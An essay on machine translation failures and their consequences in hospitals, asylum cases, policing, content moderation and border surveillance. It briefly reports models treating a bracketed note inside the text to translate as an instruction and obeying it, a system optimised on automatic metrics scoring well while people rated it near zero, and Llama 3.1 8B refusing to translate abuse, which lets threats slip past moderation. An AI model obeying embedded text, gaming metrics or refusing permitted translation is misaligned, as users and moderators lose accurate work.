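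The gap was smallest where the English stated the gender, but even there the feminine versions took 36 per cent longer. All the sentences referred to people in ways that required a gender, as CVs and biographies often do, so the average gap would be smaller for other kinds of text.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what a client would pay for the Italian corrections. At rates based on the amount of editing, the feminine version would cost €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30. This 14 per cent difference could easily have been smaller, because the feminine edits only just crossed the threshold for a higher rate. If the client instead pays by the length of the source text, both versions cost the same and the translator is not paid for the extra work.

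Newer systems still have the problem. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, translated 1,827 sentences from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. All 15 systems, including GPT-5 and Google Translate, favoured masculine job titles. In the Basque Country, 96.5 per cent of housekeepers are women, but the study's bias score implies that about 85 per cent of the Spanish translations were masculine. Not every masculine form is a mistake, since Spanish uses the masculine when a person's gender is unknown. Matching the employment figures would not solve the problem either, because a system could do that and still misgender every male housekeeper.

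*ConGA* (2026) reports a similar masculine default in language models that translate from English into Italian. Stereotypes can also lead systems to use feminine forms when the context indicates men. When Zouhar and colleagues asked for a Czech translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record," Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine word for the nurses.

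### Negations, names, missing text and dialects

Training a translator reduces its average error over all *n* tokens of the reference translation:

loss = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

This formula can produce a reversed negation because it gives "not" the same weight as "the". If a system gives "not" a low probability in a 15-word instruction and the other 14 words high probabilities, only one of the 15 terms is low.

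A similar problem affects names and numbers. Alastruey and colleagues found a Swedish sentence about a cucumber that became a sentence about a tomato in English. The two words appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are probably similar too. In another example, a coffee that cost 5 euros a day and 1,300 euros a year became $5 and $1,300. Translated web pages often convert prices for local readers, and a system trained on them may learn to change the currency without converting the amount. Systems can also invent people, as in an example from Zouhar and colleagues where the model Gemma 4 turned *Frnk*, a Czech word like "whoosh" at the start of a sentence, into a man called Frank.

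Older statistical systems kept track of which source words they had translated. Neural systems usually have no such record, which makes it easier for them to omit or add text. One system translated "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, into Arabic as "Have you seen the rabbit?" Language models can also process text they are meant to translate as an instruction. Zouhar and colleagues asked for a French translation of an English text that began with a bracketed note giving Japanese as the target language. Most language models left out the note and translated the rest into Japanese. Google Translate correctly translated everything into French.

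Systems also tend to treat a dialect as the standard language. In one French example, two models translated *mon pain*, slang for "my crush", literally as "my bread". When translating into a dialect, a system may write the standard language instead. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), dedicated neural translators tend towards the language varieties most common in their training data, while language models are easier to steer with examples.

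Egyptian Arabic shows how serious this can be. Alastruey and colleagues found that human judges often marked down translations into it for using Modern Standard Arabic, a problem that no automatic metric detected. In the annual competition reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), human annotators scored nine systems below 4 out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic and nine others between 29 and 77. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, so the fault must have been obvious. Using the wrong variety of Arabic is a plausible explanation, because most of the low-scoring systems did well in other languages.

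### Parallel data and the detour through English

Translation systems learn mainly from parallel data, which consists of texts paired with their translations. Alastruey and colleagues call a language high-resource if it has at least 50 million sentence pairs. Many languages have little parallel text beyond the Bible, and the large multilingual collections contain too much formal and religious writing. A system trained on these texts may translate a parable better than an everyday message, such as a text about a fever.

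Developers can add synthetic training pairs by machine-translating text from the smaller language into English. The system then has genuine sentences in the smaller language to imitate, but errors in the English teach it wrong translations.

Most parallel data pairs a language with English. Connecting 100 languages directly would require 9,900 translation directions, whereas going through English, known as pivoting, requires only 198. But pivoting can lose distinctions that the source and target languages make and English does not. The Spanish *Mi amiga es médica* indicates that the friend is a woman. In English it becomes "My friend is a doctor", and a system translating that into French may well write *Mon ami est médecin*, which makes the friend a man even though each step is defensible. The distinction between polite and familiar forms of "you" can be lost in the same way.

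Errors also accumulate when text is translated through an intermediate language. If each of the two steps preserves the meaning of 90 per cent of sentences and the errors are independent, only 81 per cent keep their meaning after both. A multilingual model can avoid the intermediate step by translating directly, although its training data may contain few examples of that language pair.

English dominates testing too. In 13 of the 16 directions that Kocmi and colleagues' annotators judged, the source language was English.

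### What a quality score can hide

BLEU, a long-established metric, counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here *p₁* is the share of the translation's single words that also occur in the reference, *p₂* is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. BP penalises short translations. It is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the translation.

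Suppose the reference is "Do not take more than two tablets a day unless your doctor tells you to." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, three possible translations score as follows:

| Translation | BLEU | Meaning |
|---|---:|---|
| Take more than two tablets a day unless your doctor tells you to. | 0.86 | Reversed |
| Do not take more than ten tablets a day unless your doctor tells you to. | 0.80 | Wrong dose |
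| Take no more than two tablets daily unless a doctor advises it. | 0.20 | Correct |

BLEU is meant for whole collections of text, where such accidents partly even out, but an average can still hide a dangerous mistake. A system that scores 90 on 999 sentences and 0 on the one about the tablets averages 89.9, so it would rank above a system that scores 89 on all 1,000.

COMET is a learned metric designed to measure meaning instead of shared words. It converts the source, the translation and the reference into vectors, and a neural network computes a score from them. The network is trained to match human ratings. Some versions need no reference.

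Learned metrics are better, but still unreliable in some cases. In the Swedish, Italian, Romanian and English translations that Alastruey and colleagues examined by hand, automatic metrics generally matched human judgments of reversed meanings and obvious inventions. But they scored translations too highly when one key word was wrong, as with the tomato. The best metric's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings for translation between high-resource languages, but only 0.49 between lower-resource ones, where translation most needs improvement.

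On Zouhar and colleagues' difficult examples, a version of the automatic metric COMET that uses no reference translation scored Google Translate at 69.8 and the human translations at 60.4. Human judges, who didn't see the checking rules, scored Google Translate at 39.4 and the human translations at 81.4.

Training a system to raise its metric scores can make the problem worse. Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers used automatic metrics in training, ranked first on automatic scores in all but one of the translation directions that Kocmi and colleagues evaluated. It ranked first for English to Egyptian Arabic, but people gave those translations 3.2 out of 100.

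Human ratings of translation quality can also be unreliable. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that agreement between annotators varies substantially with the language pair, the subject matter and the method of marking errors.

### Languages offered and languages translated well

The table gives some of Kocmi and colleagues' human ratings, out of 100. Different people rated each language, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

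| From English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Professional translator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ukrainian | 90.3 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| Chinese | 83.8 | 86.9 | 82.1 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 53.0 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 47.8 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 55.7 | 78.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |

In Ukrainian and Chinese, both systems were close to the professional translator or better. In Estonian and Icelandic, Claude 4 was 30 to 40 points behind, so the choice of system matters much more there. Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, did well despite having relatively little data, perhaps because it is closely related to Hindi. The Maasai figures are of little use, since even the human translation scored under 10 and the annotators hardly agreed with one another.

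These systems date from 2025, and newer ones are better. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all the rules on 44 per cent of Zouhar and colleagues' examples and GPT-5.6 Sol on 35 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Google Translate. The collection includes only examples that most of the tested systems got wrong, so these figures don't measure how well the systems translate ordinary text.

The number of languages a service offers is a poor guide to its quality. Meta's Omnilingual MT accepts text in about 1,600 languages. Its developers estimate that it handles just over 400 of them well enough as source languages, about twice as many as earlier models. It can translate into about 1,200 with what they call "non-trivial performance", a low standard. Much of the evidence for the smallest languages comes from Bible translations. Meta also built a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages but tested it on only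 30.

Alastruey and colleagues found that many models can understand a small language but fail to write it. This puts its speakers at a disadvantage, because officials may be able to read their posts in English well before the speakers can read an official's reply in their own language.

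## Machine translation in hospitals, asylum cases and policing

To judge whether machine translation protects or harms people, we need to know what they would have had without it. A system that mistranslates one sentence in ten can greatly help a patient who would otherwise have had nothing to read, but it is a poor choice when the hospital could have called an interpreter.

### Haitian Creole after the 2010 earthquake

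On 12 January 2010, an earthquake devastated Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince. Aid workers arrived from many countries, and most did not know Haitian Creole. Survivors texted the number 4636, at times sending up to 5,000 messages an hour, and most responders could not use these messages until someone translated them into English.

A week after the earthquake, a Microsoft employee in the field asked the company's translation team whether it had a Haitian Creole system or could make one. Lewis (2010), in *Haitian Creole*, describes how the team built one in 4 days, 17 hours and 30 minutes. It was a statistical system, an older type that learns which words and phrases correspond by counting them in translated texts. The team had few such texts, and inconsistent spelling made them less useful. If a word appears 30 times in three spellings, the system may have only ten examples of each. The team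 reduced this variation where it could and got help from Haitian Creole speakers. When Microsoft (2010) announced the system on 24 January, it also asked the public for dictionaries and translated sentences.

It was the first publicly available system of its kind for Haitian Creole, but people translated the text messages, about 80,000 in all. Volunteers did most of the work at first, and paid workers in the Haitian town of Mirebalais gradually took over. Some of them used a simple dictionary-based program, but the statistical systems from Microsoft and Google played no direct part. Haiti is therefore good evidence that developers can build a usable translator within days, but it offers little evidence that the translator saved lives.

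### When the alternative is no translation

Translators are also in short supply outside disasters. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). About half of the adults among them report at least one language barrier in health care.

Many hospitals have no system for translating written instructions, so emergency staff use Google Translate. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) recruited 65 physicians for an experiment. Of these, 17 per cent said they used Google Translate monthly when writing discharge instructions, which tell patients what to do after leaving hospital, and another 14 per cent said they used it more often.

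Suppose a hospital sends 100 patients home with English instructions they cannot read, and 20 of them take a medicine wrongly as a result. With machine-translated instructions, only 8 do, so machine translation is better than no translation. But if a translator could have prepared the instructions within an hour and reduced the number to 2, choosing machine translation harmed 6 more people than using the translator would have.

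The 8 may also include patients who would have been safe with the English sheet, because they would have known they could not read it and might have asked a neighbour or called the hospital. A fluent but wrong translation gives them no reason to ask.

### What studies of discharge instructions found

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) tested Google Translate on 100 sets of emergency department discharge instructions containing 647 sentences. Human translators put the output back into English for the researchers to compare with the original. Google had translated 92 per cent of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81 per cent into Chinese.

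According to Carroll's report in Physician's Weekly, 15 Spanish and 50 Chinese sentences, or 2 and 8 per cent of all the sentences, could have caused significant harm. An article by Kurtzman for the researchers' own university gives 2 and 8 per cent as shares of the inaccurate translations, which makes the errors sound much less dangerous than they were. The actual shares were 28 per cent for Spanish and 40 per cent for Chinese.

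The risk to a patient is also higher than the risk per sentence, because the average set of instructions had six or seven sentences. If the harmful errors were spread at random, about 14 per cent of patients reading Spanish and 41 per cent of those reading Chinese would have received at least one. The true figures could be lower, since one badly written sheet may contain several errors.

Bad writing caused many of these mistranslations. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the original English was often inaccurate or idiosyncratic, or used abbreviations. An English-speaking patient can usually guess what a misspelled instruction means, but a translator may turn it into a different instruction. Hospitals could therefore prevent some harm by having physicians write short, complete sentences, whichever translator they use.

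Spanish and Chinese have far more training data than most languages. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers of seven languages to judge translations of 20 common discharge phrases. Google Translate kept the meaning in 82.5 per cent of 400 judgements overall, ranging from 94 per cent for Spanish to 55 per cent for Armenian. With only about three judges per language, the figure for any one language is rough, but the gap between Spanish and Armenian is too wide to dismiss.

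One Armenian translation told patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain, where the original said ibuprofen. A Chinese translation told patients whose level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high to stop taking soybeans instead of the drug. The second mistake is more dangerous because patients are less likely to notice it. They might well stop eating soy and keep taking a drug that could make them bleed.

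Google has since updated its system, and language models can now translate too. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared Google Translate with ChatGPT-4 on instructions written for individual patients. Both translated at least 90 per cent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. The Chinese result looks like an improvement on the 2019 result, though the studies used different texts and judges. ChatGPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

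Even at 90 per cent accuracy per sentence, a sheet of seven sentences would have a 48 per cent chance of being entirely accurate if errors were independent. Many of the errors would be harmless, but a physician who cannot read the translation cannot tell which ones.

### Can physicians catch the errors?

Physicians could rely on two kinds of warning. A quality estimation program scores a translation without comparing it with a human one. In back-translation, a machine translates the output back into English so that the physician can compare it with the original.

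Mehandru and colleagues tested quality labels and back-translation in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They showed 65 physicians, none of whom knew Chinese, 28 sentences from real discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then repeated the task with the same sentences, 30 of them with a quality label and 35 with a back-translation. Bilingual physicians had already judged whether each translation was adequate and how dangerous its errors were.

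The quality labels came from a version of COMET, the learned metric described earlier. It labelled each translation for the physician as consistent with the source, retaining most of its meaning, or missing significant parts. Nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate to life-threatening risk. COMET gave two of these nine the best label and only two the worst.

The main measure rewarded correct decisions and penalised wrong ones, in proportion to the physician's confidence. Quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation left it almost unchanged, at 8.6 compared with 7.9. On the dangerous sentences, however, the physicians who saw back-translations did much better:

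| Sentence in the instructions | Risk from the Chinese translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality label |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and changes to three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee." | High | 91% | 37% |
| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

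A plausible explanation is that back-translation shows the specific error. A physician who sees the wrong dose in English knows not to hand over the sheet, but can't tell from "retains most of the meaning" whether the dose was lost.

But physicians with back-translations did worse than the others on adequate translations, so they may partly have become more suspicious of all translations. Translating the text back can introduce an error that makes a good translation look bad, or undo an error and make a bad translation look good. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

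Excessive suspicion would matter more in a real hospital than in the experiment, for which the researchers had chosen difficult sentences. Thirteen of the 28 translations were inadequate, whereas only 19 per cent of the Chinese translations in the 2019 study were inaccurate. A physician who rejects many good translations does little harm if a human translator can take over, but otherwise leaves patients with nothing to read. The experiment also involved only one pair of languages and did not test whether patients understood the instructions.

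### How a changed pronoun can discredit an asylum claim

A mistranslated discharge sheet can harm a patient who follows it, and a mistranslation in an asylum case can make someone look like a liar.

Applicants for asylum in the United States usually have to give their account of what happened to them more than once, first on a form in English and then in answer to questions from an asylum officer, an immigration judge or both. Those who cannot afford a translator may use an app to translate their written account. Asylum offices generally require applicants to bring their own interpreter to the interview, so an official may end up comparing a machine translation of the written account with a human interpreter's version of the spoken one.

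In 2023, the technology news site Rest of World described the case of a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. She had said in her interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people, and a US judge rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who worked with her, later checked the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

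The translation tool changed one pronoun, which made two accounts of the same event conflict, and the judge took the conflict as a sign that the woman was not telling the truth. Under the US REAL ID Act of 2005, a judge who weighs all the circumstances may base a credibility finding on an inconsistency that is not central to the claim. Many applicants left home without documents, so their testimony is their main evidence, and they have little else if the judge does not believe it.

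Mistranslated names and dates can cause similar problems. Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported in 2023 that translation apps had turned applicants' names into months of the year and given wrong time frames. In Afghanistan, for example, Asad is both a man's name and a month that begins in late July. If an app writes "August" where an applicant named a man who threatened her, her account no longer identifies him and includes a date she never gave. A wrong arrival date can be even more damaging, because applicants generally have to file within a year of entering the country.

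The Guardian reported in 2023 on a woman who had called her abusive father *mi jefe*. The phrase is slang for "my father" in some Spanish-speaking countries, but it appeared in her asylum application as its literal meaning, "my boss". Officials denied her claim. The error could have mattered legally, since violence by a relative and violence by an employer may support different grounds for asylum.

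The evidence that machine translation changed the decision is strongest for the Pashto-speaking woman, because the judge relied on a discrepancy that the tool had created. In the case of *mi jefe*, the denial followed a mistranslation, but officials may have had other reasons. Much of what reporters know about such errors comes from Respond Crisis Translation, an organisation that provides human translators and campaigns for their use. Its staff are well placed to find mistakes, but they mostly see cases where something has gone wrong, so their experience cannot be used to estimate how often machine translation changes a decision. To be confident that a mistranslation changed a particular decision, an investigator would need the original statement, the judge's reasons and, ideally, a new decision based on a corrected translation.

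Human interpreters also create false inconsistencies. In *He v. Ashcroft* (2003), a US appeals court recognised that unreliable translation can undermine the evidence for finding an applicant not credible. A judge who notices a discrepancy in testimony translated by either a person or a program should therefore ask for the original wording before asking why the applicant changed their story.

Having the applicant's own app translate the English back is a poor way to check it. If the English wrongly has "we" and the app turns it back into the Pashto for "I", the applicant will approve the mistake. US immigration rules require a competent translator to certify that a translated document is accurate, which would catch many such errors if the translator compared the document with the original. The certificate adds no protection if a friend signs it without being able to read both languages.

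### A greeting mistaken for a threat

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. According to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, the post was a photograph of him leaning against a bulldozer at his workplace in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook automatically translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

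The police said the bulldozer had added to their suspicion, because attackers had used such vehicles before. They questioned the man and released him after a few hours, when they realised their mistake. Facebook apologised for the translation.

No officer who could read Arabic had looked at the post before the arrest. Whoever first alerted the police to the post, or the officers who connected it with the bulldozer, could have asked an Arabic speaker what it said. A supervisor could have insisted on a human translation before allowing an arrest. The officers who found the man could have asked him what he had written before taking him away. Even someone with no Arabic could have compared the Hebrew and English versions and noticed that they differed, which should have raised some doubt.

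Aid workers in Haiti faced thousands of messages an hour in a language few of them knew. The Israeli police had a single caption, written in a language spoken all around them, which a competent reader could have checked in seconds. The police could have used the automatic translation to flag the post for review, as a moderator might use a hate score, but they treated it as evidence of a threat.

The photograph also made the wrong translation more believable, because "attack them" under a picture of a bulldozer confirmed a fear the police already had. Someone who read the same words under a picture of a birthday cake would probably suspect the translator. Schroeder and colleagues found that seeing a machine's answer first can sway a reviewer, so the Arabic speaker should ideally read the original before seeing the translation or hearing what the police suspect.

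This was harm from error, since an accurate translation would have prevented the arrest.

### What US rules require

American hospitals must follow regulations on machine translation issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The regulations cover health programmes that receive federal money, along with some others. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the eCFR, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

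Most discharge instructions seem to meet at least one of these conditions. A physician who hands over unreviewed Google Translate output because no translator is available is therefore probably breaking the rule, even if the translation helps the patient.

Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* quotes the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as saying that all the studies it had reviewed found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". That summary of the research is too sweeping. Khoong, who led the 2019 study, told Kurtzman that Google Translate was "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all". Still, the rate of harmful sentences in Chinese, one in twelve, is reason enough to have someone check the translations.

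Federal policy on language access has since moved in the other direction. In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the country's official language and revoked a 2000 order directing agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The new order does not require agencies to stop offering services in other languages.

The Attorney General's July 2025 memo, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224*, goes further by committing the Department of Justice to reducing "non-essential multilingual services" and encouraging other agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money. It calls for accurate translation of information that an agency considers mission-critical, but does not mention human review.

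The Department of Justice also suspended LEP.gov, its website on language access, and promised new guidance within 180 days, by about 10 January 2026. In March 2026, its *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) page still listed the site as suspended pending new guidance. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the asylum offices, withdrew its 2011 guidance for organisations it funds.

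The hospital rule has survived two other changes. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce protections against national-origin discrimination, and the other provisions remain in force, according to the official notice in the Federal Register (2026). The following month, HHS stopped treating policies as discriminatory under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act merely because of their effects. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, points out that this change is limited to Title VI. The review requirement is in separate regulations.

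The hospital rule has a weaker legal basis than its wording suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* (2025), language-access duties have mostly rested on the idea that offering services only in English can amount to discrimination by national origin. The Justice Department now argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that language is not interchangeable with national origin. Opponents of the hospital rule could use the same reasoning. Because these duties are mostly in regulations, this or a future administration could also change them without a new law.

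The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* replies that the order and the memo apply only to federal agencies and leave the duties of state health departments and other recipients of federal money unchanged. This is right about the duties, but the memo also affects enforcement. It tells agencies to stop relying on discriminatory effects under Title VI, and private individuals have been unable to sue on that basis since a 2001 Supreme Court decision. A patient who receives a bad translation may therefore need a federal agency to enforce even a clear rule.

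### Wider access or qualified interpreters?

Supporters of wider use can point out that a strict rule may leave some patients worse off. Machine translation is available at any hour, costs almost nothing and can produce written instructions to take home. Even patients who have had an interpreter need something in writing. Mehandru and colleagues cite research showing that people often need more than a spoken explanation to remember what to do after leaving hospital. A translation app may also let a woman talk to her doctor without her husband or child in the room.

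Interpreters have advantages that are hard to measure sentence by sentence. They can ask what a speaker meant, recognise a regional phrase, notice that a patient is nodding without understanding, and stop a conversation that has gone wrong. They can also answer questions about their own mistakes.

The strongest argument for machine translation is that it is better than nothing, but that argument also depends on managers not using the technology to justify offering nothing else. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14224* cites a report that the Trump administration cancelled a contract for translating calls to US Citizenship and Immigration Services in March 2025. Staff were to end a call if they did not speak the caller's language. If the agency later gave those callers a translation app, it could truthfully say the app was better than nothing, but only because it had cancelled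 the contract.

Machine translation also tends to be least reliable in the languages for which interpreters are hardest to find. A US hospital can generally find a Spanish interpreter more easily than an Armenian one, and Taira and colleagues found that Google Translate was far more accurate in Spanish than in Armenian. An average across all patients would mostly reflect the Spanish speakers and could make machine translation seem to work for everyone.

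The hospital rule lets staff temporarily rely on an unqualified adult, or even a child, to interpret when there is an imminent threat to someone's safety and no qualified interpreter is immediately available. A qualified interpreter must later confirm or add to what was said. This section of the rule has no similar exception for software. Regulators could reasonably allow machine translation on the same terms, including the later check, since a current system will often cover more medical vocabulary than a child knows.

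## Translation and classification combined in moderation and surveillance

A platform or government agency with millions of posts in many languages can't have people read every translation, so it may run the translations through a classifier first. A typical system collects posts, detects their languages, translates them into English, scores the translations for hate or emotion, and passes the highest-scoring posts to a moderator or official. If that person doesn't know the original language, nobody compares the translation with the original.

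### How the errors combine

Suppose 1,000 posts contain threats. Translation preserves the meaning of 90 per cent of the threats, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of those. If the system catches none of the mistranslated threats, it catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 810 in total. It misses 19 per cent, although a test of the classifier on English threats would suggest a miss rate of 10 per cent.

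A mistranslated threat can still get caught, for example if the translation loses the target but keeps the word "kill". If *t* is the share of threats whose meaning survives translation, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *m* the share of mistranslated threats that it catches anyway, then

share of threats caught = t × c + (1 − t) × m

With *m* at 30 per cent, the system catches 84 per cent of the threats instead of 81. If it also misidentifies the language of 5 per cent of the threats and misses all of those, the share it catches falls from 81 per cent to 77.

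Translation into English can also make a harmless post read like a threat. Suppose this happens to one in every thousand of the 999,000 harmless posts. The classifier flags 90 per cent of these, or 899 posts. Even if it flags no other harmless posts, fewer than half of its flags are correct (810 of 1,709). Retraining the classifier won't help, because it classifies the English text correctly. A moderator who reads only the English will probably also take these posts for threats.

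Even a literal translation can mislead a classifier. In Lebanese Arabic, people say *to'borni*, "may you bury me", to those they love. An emotion detector given the English translation could easily label a mother's message to her son as despair.

### A call for killing in Burmese

In 2018, Facebook offered a feature that translated Burmese posts into English. Reuters tried it on a post from August 2017 that urged readers to kill every "kalar" they saw in Myanmar and leave none alive. *Kalar* is an insulting word for the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The feature translated the post as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

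The example comes from *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018), a Reuters investigation that found more than 1,000 examples of content attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. According to Arab News' *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after anti-Rohingya posts*, Facebook switched off its Burmese translation feature on 28 August 2018, and a spokeswoman said that the Reuters article and user feedback had prompted the decision.

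The error shows that a translation can completely hide a threat. Neither an English-language classifier nor a moderator who knew no Burmese would have had reason to flag the sentence about the rainbow. But the translation feature was for readers, so the example does not establish that Facebook's moderation software ever relied on such translations. Reuters also chose a striking case, so it doesn't indicate how often the translator failed.

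The translation error cannot explain the violence either, because anyone in Myanmar who might have acted on the post could read it in Burmese. Religious groups had been fighting there since 2012, as Laursen (2018) reported in Fortune, and the conflict had already displaced 140,000 people. When United Nations investigators called Facebook a useful instrument for people seeking to spread hate, they were describing the platform as a whole. A correct translation might have helped outsiders notice the post sooner.

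Facebook also missed hate speech in Burmese for reasons that better translation would not have fixed. Its software had trouble with the way fonts displayed the script. According to Global Voices, the company also said that users reported few bad posts, which it blamed on its reporting tools, the font problems and users' unfamiliarity with its rules.

Facebook told Frontier Myanmar that by November 2018 it had 99 experts reviewing posts in Myanmar's languages (*On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*). It also said that it had found 63 per cent of the hate speech it removed there before anyone reported it, up from 13 per cent in an earlier quarter. The percentage covers only hate speech that Facebook removed, so the company could report 63 per cent even if it removed 100 posts and left up 1,000.

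### Translate first, or classify the original?

An operator can avoid translation errors by classifying posts in their original language, but this usually requires labelled examples, which are scarce in many languages. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared this approach with translating first, across 17 languages. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

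| Classifier applied to the original text | Languages in which translating first worked better |
|---|---:|
| Best available classifier trained on other kinds of text | 13 of 16 |
| The same multilingual classifier for both approaches | 12 of 16 |
| Best available classifier trained on the same kind of text | 3 of 7 |

An operator with no suitable training data therefore has reason to consider translating first, while one with good examples in the original language will more often do better without translation. The 13 of 16 result somewhat overstates translation's advantage, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations of translator and English classifier after seeing the results, and had fewer classifiers to choose from for the original languages. The comparison using one classifier for both approaches reduces this bias, and translation still did better in most languages.

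Translation helped most in languages that already had plenty of online text and good machine translation. Languages with little labelled data often have poor machine translation too. The study warns that translating text before classifying it could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages, even if it improves detection on average.

Some language models also refuse to translate abuse, as researchers found with Llama 3.1 8B. If the classifier receives "I can't help with that" instead of a translated threat, it will score the post as harmless. The worst posts could then be the most likely to drop out of the moderators' queue.

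Extra training on translation reduced refusals in every language. People checked a sample of the texts originally refused in five languages and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. But overall detection improved in only 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more data.

In six of seven low-resource languages, translating the text and giving it to an older type of classifier worked better than asking Llama 3.1 8B to judge toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B is now an old model, and current ones should do better.

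These results show general trends and are less reliable for any one language. The study used different datasets for different languages, with labels that ranged from hate speech to general rudeness. AUC also doesn't account for the base rate, so it cannot show what share of a platform's flags would be correct.

*Code-Mixed Telugu-English Hate Speech Detection* (2025) translated Telugu posts into English with Google Translate, then trained several models on the translations. Accuracy generally rose, but F1 fell for several models. The paper attributes the fall to Telugu expressions of hate that have no direct English equivalent.

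Translating posts before classifying them can raise accuracy while lowering F1. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful. A classifier working in Telugu catches 70 of them and wrongly flags 60 harmless posts, which gives an accuracy of 91 per cent and an F1 of 0.61. A classifier working on translations of the same posts catches 50 and wrongly flags 20, so accuracy rises to 93 per cent and F1 falls to 0.59. A platform that looked only at accuracy would see this as an improvement, although 20 more hateful posts stay up.

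Using both methods could recover some of the missed posts. If a classifier working in the original language catches 70 per cent of threats, the translation system catches 81 per cent and their misses are independent, together they catch 94 per cent. Combining them also produces more false flags, so the operator would need more moderators who can read the original language.

### Emotion scores at the US border

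Surveillance agencies can use the same chain of programs to look for critics. Reports about such systems often mix up what a vendor says its product can do, what an agency has bought, what the agency has confirmed using, and what happened to people as a result.

In 2023, the technology news site 404 Media published documents about ONYX, a social media tool made by Fivecast. The site had obtained them from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and other agencies under freedom of information law. One of Fivecast's documents includes charts of emotions such as anger and disgust. The charts are good evidence that Fivecast offered emotion detection, but not that it worked.

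CBP's documents are evidence of a purchase. They describe a pilot of Fivecast in March 2021 and include a statement of work from May 2023, according to a later 404 Media report. CBP also confirmed that it uses technology to analyse public information about travellers who it believes may threaten public safety, national security or lawful trade and travel. beSpacific's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’* reproduces that statement but does not establish that an officer ever used an emotion score to stop a traveller.

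The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP, lists a tool that searches social media for security risks and can translate text. DHS adds that an officer reviews possible matches manually and that the output is not "the sole basis for action or decision making". This review can catch translation errors if the officer can read the original. The software could still determine which travellers an officer looks at.

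Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another part of DHS, has a longer record of using such software. According to a user guide obtained by 404 Media, the department began using a system called GOST in 2014. A 2016 pilot was meant to look for people from certain countries who might have overstayed their visas. ICE paid the vendor, Giant Oak, more than $10 million from 2017, and a contract with DHS ended in August 2022.

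ICE has since signed a five-year, $5.7 million contract for software from Zignal Labs. According to the headline of Neowin's *ICE now using AI software*, the software can search eight billion posts a day. The contract does not show how many posts ICE staff actually search or what they do with the results.

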